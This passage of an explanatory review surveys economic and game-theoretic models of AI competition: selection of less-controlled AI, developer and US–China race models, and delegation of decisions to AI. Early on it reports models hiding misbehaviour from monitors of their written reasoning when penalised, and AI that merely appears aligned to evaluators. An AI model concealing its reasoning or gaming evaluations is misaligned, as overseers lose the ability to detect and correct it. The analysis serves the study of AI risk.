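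Customers could prevent this by taking more than about 4.8% of the careless company's business elsewhere each round, the same threshold as before. Airline passengers have a strong reason to leave a careless airline because they are on board when a plane crashes. But customers' preference for safe products does not protect people who are not customers, so a company that uses AI to cut corners may profit while harming its competitors, its former employees or the public.

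Boudry and Friederich's stronger point is that deception cannot explain where an AI's selfishness came from, because an AI that hides its selfishness to avoid removal must already be selfish. This works against stories in which an AI plots to survive. But an AI can benefit from fooling people without planning to, as in Harris's model. If evaluators reward the appearance of good behavior, systems that merely appear good will spread. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalized AI models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehavior instead of giving it up.

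Part of the disagreement comes from Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness, which counts an obedient AI as selfish if it replaces a worker. Such an AI spreads because its owner likes it, so domestication doesn't prevent its spread. The critique therefore weakens Hendrycks's claim that competition will produce AI that seeks power for itself. It doesn't weaken the claim that competition moves work and decisions from people to machines, which is all that gradual disempowerment requires.

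### What economists learned about selection in markets

Economists have used a similar argument about companies since 1950, when Armen Alchian published *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He argued that managers cannot maximize profit because they don't know what their choices will lead to, but that companies that make a profit still survive and the others close, whatever their managers intended. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows where the stations are can predict which road will still have traffic without knowing the travelers' plans.

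Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), which also defends unrealistic assumptions. He argued that economists could treat companies as if they maximized profit, because companies that fall far short of maximizing it lose resources and shrink. Hendrycks's argument has the same form, with less-controlled AI in place of profit-maximizing companies.

In Alchian's weaker version, a company has to make a profit against its existing rivals to survive, but its performance may be far from the best possible. In 1964, Sidney Winter pointed out another gap in Friedman's claim. A profitable company spreads its way of doing business only if it keeps doing business that way as it grows. Friedman had ignored this condition, which corresponds to the transmission term in the Price equation.

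Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied a related claim, that markets reward accurate beliefs. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), they proved that traders with accurate beliefs drive out the others if three conditions hold. Traders must be able to trade on every possible outcome, they must all be equally patient, and the economy's total resources must stay within fixed limits. Without these conditions, traders with worse beliefs can survive and even take over.

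For example, suppose two traders bet on a weighted coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and the winning bets share the pool. An accurate trader puts 60% of her stake on heads and 40% on tails. A mistaken trader thinks the coin is fair and splits his stake evenly. If both reinvest 95% of their wealth each round and spend the rest, her wealth grows by about 2% per round relative to his, and eventually she owns nearly everything. But if he reinvests 98%, his wealth grows by about 1% per round relative to hers, and he ends up with nearly everything despite being wrong about the coin.

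How traders handle risk also matters, as Blume and Easley showed in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992). If the accurate trader bet all her wealth on heads because heads is more likely, she would lose everything the first time the coin landed tails. Wealth compounds, so one very bad round can outweigh many good ones.

The same is true of less-controlled AI. Suppose it spreads 5% faster in 19 rounds out of 20, but in the remaining round a scandal makes customers drop 80% of all less-controlled systems. Its average growth factor per round, relative to controlled AI, is 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 1.0075, which suggests that it will slowly spread. But over 20 rounds the ratio of less-controlled to controlled AI changes by a factor of

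1.05^19 × 0.2 = 0.51

so it falls by about half. If scandals hit different products at different times instead, the average would apply, and less-controlled AI would spread. Systems built on the same model can fail together, which makes the shared scandal a realistic case. However, a scandal might also turn customers against AI in general, including the controlled kind, and then it would do less to reverse the trend.

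### Models in which people choose their AI

Economists found these conditions by writing down models, and the economist Tyler Cowen thought Hendrycks should do the same. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution in April 2023, Cowen objected that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from verbal arguments, although evolutionary biology and economics are full of models. Cowen asked for a model with two features.

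Cowen argued that people keep and recommend AI that pleases them, at least in the early days. Some people might want ruthless AI, but he said he does not look for ruthless research assistants. He also pointed to incentive contracts, which employers use to pay for results when they cannot watch the work. If AI systems are indifferent to risk, such contracts might get the best possible work out of them. Systems that dislike risk would do less than the ideal amount, but often still a lot.

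An incentive contract has to make cheating unprofitable. If a company gains $5 by letting its AI break a rule, and inspectors catch one case in five, the fine must be more than $25. A company with money to lose will respond to such a fine, but an AI system has no money of its own. People would have to threaten to take away something else, such as computing power, and the threat would have to change how the system behaves.

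*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models users who consult several AI providers, none of which fully shares their interests. Competition can give these users the full benefit of a perfectly aligned AI if some weighted average of the providers' goals matches the users' own. Its example is a doctor who consults AI models from drug companies. Suppose three drugs are really worth 5, 7 and 4 to a patient, and each company's model values its own drug 4 points too high and the other two 2 points too low:

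| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Company B's model | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Company C's model | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 4 |

The condition holds because the biases cancel out. It would fail if all three companies wanted doctors to prescribe more drugs of every kind, because averaging their goals would not remove a shared bias. Hendrycks worries about traits of this sort that every provider might profit from, such as a tendency to make users dependent.

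*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) turns the selection argument into an experiment. AI agents based on language models earn money by answering arithmetic problems and go bankrupt if their balance falls below zero. One version of the market rewards accuracy, and another rewards agents for using little text. The setup can test whether a market selects for the traits it rewards, but it can't test whether the market also selects for hidden traits such as scheming, because the agents have no opportunity to scheme.

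Lo and Zhao's model comes closest to what Cowen asked for. An AI system can be aligned, which means that it spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to humans, or self-directed, which means that it spends everything on its own growth. People reward aligned systems with probability *s* and mistakenly reward self-directed ones with probability 1 − *s*. The reward is *B*, as a fraction of a system's normal resources. Full alignment spreads if

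(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*

Suppose the service uses 10% of a system's resources. If people identify aligned systems correctly 90% of the time, a reward of 12.5% is enough. At 60% accuracy, the reward must be 50%. If people only guess, no reward works, because self-directed systems get it just as often. Cowen's expectation that AI will evolve to please us therefore holds in this model if people can tell which AI really serves them and reward it well enough.

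Some alignment can spread even without rewards, because AI systems that share software or infrastructure can fail together and may need people to restore them. Suppose such a failure happens in 2% of rounds, people restore only aligned systems, and helping people again reduces a system's growth factor by 10%. A group of related systems disappears at the first failure if none of them help people, and survives but grows slowly if all of them do. Lo and Zhao's formula gives the best share of aligned systems as *p*/*c*, where *p* is the chance of a failure and *c* is the reduction from helping, so the best share here is 20%. Over 50 rounds with one failure, this mixed group grows to about 13 times the size of the fully aligned one. The calculation resembles the one for the traders, where hedging also beat betting everything on the more likely outcome.

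This protection is fragile. With the same numbers, alignment disappears if people correctly identify aligned systems less than about 86% of the time. It also disappears, however accurate people are, once AI systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can restore them. If systems can invest in their own backups, the change is abrupt, because they stop serving people and put everything into backups once backups give more protection for the same resources. Growth in the number of AI systems has a similar effect, since the same human help is spread across more of them. Hendrycks argued, without a formal model, that AI would have a reason to return favors only while people could still do something for it, and Lo and Zhao's model supports this.

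The model leaves Cowen's question about incentives open, because its AI systems spread or die out but do not respond to a contract. Its main results also assume that each group passes on its behavior unchanged. As the Price equation example showed, developers who redesign every generation could outweigh this kind of selection in either direction. And 20% alignment might not be enough, since Lo and Zhao find that people can die out even when some of the AI still helps them.

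People's own behavior may be the weakest part of the arrangement. Checking which AI systems deserve support takes effort, but people who never check also benefit from better AI. If everyone benefits equally, those who skip the work do better, and checking dies out. Lo and Zhao derive this for types of people who reproduce at different rates, which would take many human generations, but it could happen much faster if people copied whichever habit took less effort. Checking can survive if careful people get some extra benefit, but only if enough others are already careful, because otherwise the AI has no incentive to be aligned and checking brings no benefit.

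## Race models in which developers trade safety for speed

Race models assume that developers think ahead, whereas the companies and AI systems in selection arguments behave in a fixed way and become more or less common. Each developer in a race model knows that its rivals want to finish first, and decides how much safety to give up for speed based on what they are likely to do. In these models, a race can end in disaster even if every developer understands the danger and wants to avoid it.

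### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losing teams' precautions make no difference. Each team values the possible outcomes as follows:

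- its own AI succeeds: 1
- another team's AI succeeds: 1 − *e*
- a disaster, whoever causes it: 0

The number *e* measures a team's enmity towards its rivals, from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leading team chooses safety level *s*, the trailing team can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ. The trailing team therefore compares two values:

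- overtaking: almost *s* − Δ
- letting the leader win: *s* × (1 − *e*)

Overtaking pays if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. To overtake, the trailing team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, which gives it at most a 20% chance of a success worth 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.2, so it has no reason to cut its safety further to overtake. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

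The leader wins in both cases and cuts safety only to stop the other team from overtaking. The leader could take every precaution and still win if the trailing team could make a binding promise not to cut corners, or if the lead were as large as the enmity between the teams. The danger therefore comes from close races between teams that badly want to beat each other.

### What the teams know and how many there are

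To study races in general, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and average the results. When µ is large, capability usually decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety. They compare three cases, in which teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's.

The last case has a simple solution. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But with *n* equal teams, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that event the cut raises the risk of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

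*s* = µ/(*e* × *n*), again up to a maximum of 1

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cannot tell where it stands, a small cut in safety is unlikely to change whether it wins. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut would put it ahead, and the leader has to respond. They thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to knowing nothing, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build such an AI. Whether it is more dangerous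 for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. At an enmity of 0.5, knowing only one's own is worse in the table, but with two teams and µ at 2 it is slightly better (a risk of 19% against 23%).

More teams usually mean more danger. When teams know everyone's capability, the danger rises because the average gap between the best two shrinks, from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five. More teams reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because only teams with low capability then take risks, and such a team is less likely to win against more rivals. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

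Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, which reduce enmity or the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) concerns a developer's promise to share extraordinary profits. In this model, such a promise would work like lower enmity, because the losers would also gain from the winner's success. The paper notes that the model gives every firm the same payoff after a disaster. That assumption matters for the question of whether a larger disaster would deter anyone.

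### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the worst outcome is worth 0, so no team ever expects winning to leave it worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) drops this restriction. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and doom is more likely once it does.

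In the model, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AGI is safe, in which case the winner gains 100 and the other firms gain nothing. There is a 60% chance that it causes a catastrophe, in which case every firm loses 100.

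- expected value of winning: 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20
- expected value of a rival winning: −0.6 × 100 = −60

Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0 to each of them. But a firm that expects someone to build it would rather take part and lose 20 than stay out and lose 60. In an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that firms suffer a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn the public about AI while spending billions to build it. According to Bueno de Mesquita, it could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up.

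Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the size of the market. Below the critical size, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above it, they make AGI more dangerous. This is probably because firms that expect AGI to leave them worse off have some reason to postpone it, but less reason when well-funded rivals are about to build it anyway.

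This complicates proposals to restrict computing power. A limit that reduces risk in a crowded market could increase it in one with two or three firms. Dziuda suggests first limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public AI project can improve the outcome in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. A firm's credible commitment to a slower and safer path can also help, because it gives competitors less reason to hurry.

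### Developers who copy whoever does best

The firms in these models calculate their best move. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead have developers imitate the most successful among them, which brings the model closer to the selection arguments. They assume that an unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one but risks, with probability *p*, a disaster that wipes out its own winnings.

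In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. Count a safe developer's average payoff as 1 when it races another safe developer and they share the prize. The other payoffs are then

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 2*s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*) |

An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one. It also finishes sooner, so its payoff per round is higher. Two developers do better if both are safe when 1 is greater than *s*(1 − *p*), or

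*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Imitation favors safety only if safe developers do better on average against an even mix of rivals. This requires 1 to be greater than 3*s*(1 − *p*), or

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger is so great that safe behavior spreads by itself. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behavior spreads even though developers would do better if all of them were safe, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range. Below 33%, unsafe behavior spreads and developers do better than if all of them were safe. Han and colleagues warn that restricting unsafe development in this range would reduce welfare.

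The last recommendation depends on the model's definition of welfare, which is the developers' average payoff. In a disaster, developers lose only their winnings. Han and colleagues also consider disasters whose losses the racers share, and find the same thresholds in a short race, but the calculation leaves out harm to the public. If each developer also lost ten times the payoff of a safe race in a disaster, unsafe development would be worth 1.5 × (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, and would be better for the group only if *p* were below about 4%. A 33% threshold would be far too high if a disaster could kill people outside the race.

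In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and the conflict can be reversed, with safe behavior spreading even though developers would earn more without it. Han and colleagues add inspectors to their model, and unsafe developers who are caught earn nothing in that round. In one example, two developers share an income of 4 per round, and safety costs each of them 1. If inspectors catch half of all unsafe work, safe behavior spreads however low the risk of disaster. Yet two safe developers earn 1 each, while two unsafe ones earn 1.5 each before accounting for disasters. If the risk is below a third, the developers would be richer with less safety and less inspection.

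The right policy therefore depends on how close the prize is. Inspection matters a great deal in a long race but much less in a short one, where a developer can afford to lose some income on the way to a prize thousands of times larger. Adding competitors widens the range of conditions in which developers' incentives conflict with their common interest. In a short race with many teams, there are no conditions in which safety spreads by itself, because at least one unsafe team is likely to take part and win.

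### The United States and China

The research organization RAND has published several models of a race between countries. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each of two countries chooses between a cautious pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe.

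In the table, A = 100, B = 20 and *x* = 25%. Each cell gives the expected payoff of the country that chooses the row, first for a shared cost of 10 and then for a shared cost of 30.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 60 / 60 | 30 / 10 |
| **Accelerated** | 70 / 50 | 50 / 30 |

At a cost of 10, each country does better to accelerate whether its rival is cautious (70 against 60) or accelerates (50 against 30). Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 30, a country still does better to accelerate if its rival does, but it now does better to be cautious if its rival is cautious (60 against 50). This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers caution if it expects caution from the other. It has two equilibria, since the countries can either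 both be cautious or both accelerate.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*) × (A − B) > *c*

and an assurance game when *c* is larger than the left-hand side, which is 20 in this example. The left-hand side is what a country gains in the race by accelerating while its rival is cautious.

Even in an assurance game, a country that doubts its rival may accelerate. Caution is the better choice only if the country thinks the probability that its rival will be cautious is above 20/*c*, where *c* is the cost of a catastrophe. This threshold is about 67% when *c* is 30, about 33% when *c* is 60, and 10% when *c* is 200. In this model, a more serious catastrophe makes cooperation possible and also reduces the trust that cooperation requires.

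Abraham and colleagues then let the race continue for an unknown number of rounds, each of which may or may not produce AGI. The countries can agree that if one ever accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. Suppose *c* is 10, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, and that a country that accelerates alone also earns an extra 5 in any round without AGI. If each round has a 50% chance of producing AGI, breaking the agreement gains a country

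0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5

This is more than the 10 it loses through the added risk, so the agreement collapses. If the chance per round is only 10%, the gain is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, and the agreement holds. Agreements are therefore easier to keep while AGI still seems far away. They also depend on whether each country can find out what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification.

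The model assumes that there is no risk if both countries are cautious, that one accelerating country creates as much risk as two, and that both governments agree about the dangers and rewards. Abraham and colleagues list several of these assumptions as limitations. They add that a country that lets its rival go first might benefit from the rival's work, which would weaken the reason to race.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, also models the United States and China but lets them sabotage each other. In the starting version, a prisoner's dilemma played once, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the countries end up in mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation can emerge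 only when he adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

If a serious enough danger turns the race into an assurance game, evidence that AI is dangerous should make restraint easier. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not. In his model, two countries are close to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it before the other does. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V to whoever deploys it, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

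- country that deploys: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- country that waits: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. A country deploys first if πV is greater than I, however large D is. With π at 50% and I at 10, it deploys if V, the value of AGI, is greater than 20.

The country's expected payoff is positive only if V is greater than 20 + D. Tan calls the values of V between 20 and 20 + D the "suicide region", because a country in it deploys AGI even though its expected payoff is negative. The region extends from 20 to 120 if D is 100, and to 1,020 if D is 1,000. In this model, a worse catastrophe widens the range of values for which racing is harmful but does not slow the race. Tan also expects that smaller disasters along the way would not deter countries, since the winner would still take everything.

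The shared loss also cancels out in RAND's table. If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better than caution by 20 points, whether the shared loss is 10 or 30. Tan's result is the right-hand column of that table. He makes the same point when he explains that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas his countries are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate.

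The left-hand column is missing from Tan's comparison. "Waiting" in his model means that the rival deploys at once, with the same chance of catastrophe. But he also assumes that safety research makes AGI safer over time, so both countries could gain from waiting together. Suppose V is 100 and D is 1,000, and a joint delay would raise π from 50% to 90%:

| | Deploys first | Waits while the other deploys |
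|---|---|---|
| Now (π = 50%) | −460 | −500 |
| After a joint delay (π = 90%) | −20 | −100 |

A country gains 40 by deploying now instead of letting its rival do so. Yet even the loser of the later race gets −100, while the winner today gets −460. If each country could count on the other to wait, neither would want to deploy now, and a larger D would make the delay more valuable. D does cancel out when a country compares deploying now with letting its rival do so, which means the size of a catastrophe cannot deter a country that believes its rival will deploy anyway, but this does not rule out an agreement to wait.

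The race may be a prisoner's dilemma, partly because a lead in AGI might bring lasting military and economic dominance, and a country might be able to hide a project until it was too late for others to respond. Confidence in its own safety work gives a country a further reason to race. Suppose a country thinks its AGI would be safe with a probability of 50% and its rival's with 40%. If D is the harm from a catastrophe, deploying first has an additional value of (0.5 − 0.4) × D, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If D is 100, the premium is 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. The harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out of the decision, and the countries that fear it most have the strongest reason to hurry. If both countries think their own AGI is safer, at least one of them is mistaken. A country that thought its rival's was safer would have a reason to hold back.

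*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma behind the case for racing, then objects that supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. The second objection matters a great deal in an assurance game, where each side's best reply is to match the other's choice, but it has little force in a true prisoner's dilemma, where the rival races regardless.

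The case for an assurance game is that extinction, or a permanent loss of control, would be much worse than losing a race. In RAND's model, *c* is the added chance of catastrophe multiplied by the loss. If a country puts the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000, ten times the value of coming first, *c* exceeds 20 when the added risk is more than 2 percentage points. If it puts the loss at 100, the added risk has to exceed 20 points. People who disagree about which game is being played may therefore accept the same theory but estimate these numbers differently.

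Restraint is stable only if both countries consider the danger serious. If one government puts the shared cost at 10 and the other at 30, the less worried one will accelerate whatever its rival does. The more worried one, knowing this, does best to accelerate too.

The choice of game also affects which agreements could work. In an assurance game, it can be enough for each side to see that the other is keeping its word. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs. In the table with a shared cost of 10, a penalty of more than 10 for accelerating would make restraint the best reply to restraint, and a penalty of more than 20 would make it the best choice whatever the other side did. Sharing the prize can also help. If the winner had to give the loser 20 of its 100, the advantage from accelerating alone would fall from 20 to 10, and any larger transfer would make restraint stable.

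The countries in Tan's model need stronger measures because each expects the other to deploy. With π at 50%, I at 10 and D at 100, eliminating the suicide region would require giving the loser about 45% of the prize. Tan also proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for up to 2D, the combined loss of both countries. Nobody could collect after an extinction, but he argues that liability could deter deployment because a developer cannot know how bad a failure would be.

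### Conclusions that survive a change of model

A larger gap between winning and losing encourages developers to cut safety in every model where the gap can vary. The gap takes the form of enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*, A − B in RAND's model and an unequal division of the prize in Tan's. The case for sharing the benefits of AI therefore holds in all of these models. The finding that more competitors increase the danger is almost as consistent. Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita, Han and their respective colleagues all report it, except when capable teams know only their own strength. RAND's and Tan's models have only two players, so they cannot be used to test this.

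The effect of a worse disaster varies between models. It makes restraint possible in RAND's model, has no effect on the decision to deploy in Tan's basic version, and speeds up the race once each side trusts only itself. In *Racing to the Precipice*, it makes the race safer. Enmity in that model is a team's loss from a rival's success divided by its loss from a disaster, both measured against its own success. If a team's own success is worth 100, a rival's success 50 and a disaster 0, enmity is 50/100, or 0.5. If a disaster is worth −900, enmity falls to 50/1,000, or 0.05, and a leader ahead by 0.2 can take every precaution. A disaster can deter the trailing team in this model because it must accept a higher risk than the leader's to overtake, whereas Tan's rivals face the same risk whoever deploys.

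In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race becomes more dangerous when developers know how close each rival is to winning, while RAND's agreements depend on verifying that rivals are keeping their promises. These are different kinds of information, so an inspection system that confirmed a developer's precautions without revealing its progress could satisfy both models. The results on repetition are harder to reconcile. Repetition can sustain cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues but makes rivalry worse in Root's, so a long race is not safer just because the players meet again.

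One developer's decision to be careful can help or backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down in response to a credible commitment. In the two-team race, a small commitment is worse than none, but a very large one reduces the risk. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level was 0.4. If the leader pledged 0.5 instead, the trailing team would overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 70%. If the leader pledged complete safety, it would still lose, but the trailing team could win with a safety level of almost 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 20%.

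All these models assume that precautions slow development, so their agreement that races are dangerous is not evidence for that assumption. Abraham and colleagues describe one way it could be wrong. Rushed development might cause minor accidents, and a public backlash might then slow the country that rushed. If this brought the cautious country's chance of being first from 25% back to 50%, its rival would gain nothing by accelerating, and any loss shared by both countries, however small, would make mutual caution stable.

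## Models of competitors handing decisions to AI

In a delegation race, each side hands more decisions to AI because its rivals do, whereas a developer in a race model accepts more risk to finish sooner. A delegation race can happen even if the AI works perfectly. Each side gives up discretion, the freedom to judge each case as it comes. It might do so because AI decides faster or more cheaply than people. It might also want its rivals to know that they face an agent that will not reverse its decisions. Decades ago, economists modeled how rivals respond to such an agent, in their case a hired manager.

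### Hiring someone who disagrees with you

In *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, Vickers (1985) argued that an owner can gain by handing decisions to someone with different preferences. His example is a monopolist facing another company that is thinking of entering its market. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the monopolist earns 10 alone, 5 if it shares the market peacefully and 2 if it starts a price war. The newcomer gains 5 if the monopolist shares the market and loses 2 if the monopolist starts a price war.

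An owner who makes his own decisions will share the market once the newcomer has arrived, because sharing earns him 5 and fighting earns him 2. The newcomer expects this, so it enters. But if the owner has already handed decisions to a manager whose pay depends on market share, the manager would fight, so the newcomer stays out and the owner earns 10.

This works only if the newcomer knows about the manager's contract and believes that the owner will not overrule him. If the newcomer enters by mistake, a price war follows that the owner never wanted. Vickers begins with a 1960 passage by the game theorist Thomas Schelling about the military version, where a government makes a threat believable by openly giving authority to a commander "of known motivation".

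### Two firms that choose how much to produce

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when rival owners both use managers in this way. In a simple case, two firms make the same product, and each unit sells for 1 − Q more than it costs to make, where Q is their total output. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1 earns

profit = q₁ × (1 − q₁ − q₂)

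Firm 1's most profitable output is (1 − q₂)/2. When both owners follow this rule, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.111.

Now suppose that firm 1's owner hires a manager and pays him partly for sales instead of profit, so that he acts as if each unit cost *b* less than it does. He produces (1 + *b* − q₂)/2, more than the owner would. Firm 2 knows this and cuts its output, because the extra supply has lowered the price. Firm 1's owner does best when *b* is 0.25, in which case firm 1 produces 1/2, firm 2 produces 1/4, and each unit earns 1/4. If both owners hire such managers, the best *b* is 0.2, and each firm produces 2/5 and earns only 1/5 per unit. The table gives firm 1's profit, then firm 2's.

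| | Firm 2's owner decides | Firm 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1's owner decides** | 0.111 / 0.111 | 0.0625 / 0.125 |
| **Firm 1 delegates** | 0.125 / 0.0625 | 0.08 / 0.08 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both owners delegate and earn less than if they had both made their own decisions. Their customers benefit, however, because total output rises from 2/3 to 4/5 and the price falls.

The incentive also depends on the number of competitors. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it wants a manager who maximizes profit. In this example the best *b* is 0.2 with two or three firms and 0.09 with ten, and it approaches zero as more firms join. In most race models, by contrast, more competitors bring more danger.

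Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows the other's contract. If firm 2 knew nothing about the new manager, it would keep producing 1/3. Firm 1 would overproduce and earn about 0.095, down from 0.111. A company that uses an AI agent could publish the agent's instructions, but its rivals would also have to believe that nobody had changed them since.

### Why the incentive reverses when firms set prices

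In the quantity game, a rival responds to higher output by producing less. But when firms sell slightly different products and compete on price, a rival responds to a price cut by cutting its own price. Each owner therefore wants a manager who is reluctant to cut prices, and pays him to keep sales low.

Suppose each firm sells 1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂ units, where p₁ is its own price above cost and p₂ is its rival's. The same steps as before give these results:

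| | Price above cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither delegates | 0.67 each | 0.444 each |
| Only firm 1 delegates | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.446 / 0.460 |
| Both delegate | 0.73 each | 0.463 each |

When firms compete on price, delegation helps both firms and customers pay higher prices. If only one firm delegates, its rival gains more than the delegating firm does. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found the same contrast, in which delegating to managers makes quantity competition fiercer but brings price competition closer to collusion.

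Competition therefore pushes owners toward aggressive agents if rivals back down, but toward restrained ones if rivals retaliate. The fastest agent also does not always win. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), firms choose how quickly their pricing algorithms learn. In any single round, a firm does better to charge the competitive price whatever its rival charges, and the algorithms eventually settle on that price. But under some conditions, firms choose learning speeds that keep prices high for a long time before that happens.

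Rivals might also delegate to the same agent. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) warns that AI agents and platforms could help companies coordinate without an explicit agreement. It identifies the games that still have only one possible outcome when players can delegate their choices to such an intermediary. In any other game, a regulator can't rely on competition to produce the expected result.

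Commitment can help people cooperate, too. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary model of groups that must reach a shared target or risk a loss. In this model, letting a ready-made agent play is the most successful strategy in the long run. In related experiments, delegation seems to have stopped people from changing course when others disappointed them. Han and colleagues say such models still need experimental tests.

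### Automated armies

Both reasons for delegating apply in the military. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends using AI in command systems but warns that events may move so fast that officers just click "accept" on whatever the system proposes. They would still have the formal power to refuse but no time to use it.

Commitment matters most for nuclear threats, because carrying one out could be suicidal and an enemy may doubt that a human would do it. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated threats may be more credible for this reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Such a state would be like Vickers's monopolist. If the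 threat works, nobody has to carry it out, but an enemy's trick or a gap in the AI's understanding could start a war that neither side wanted.

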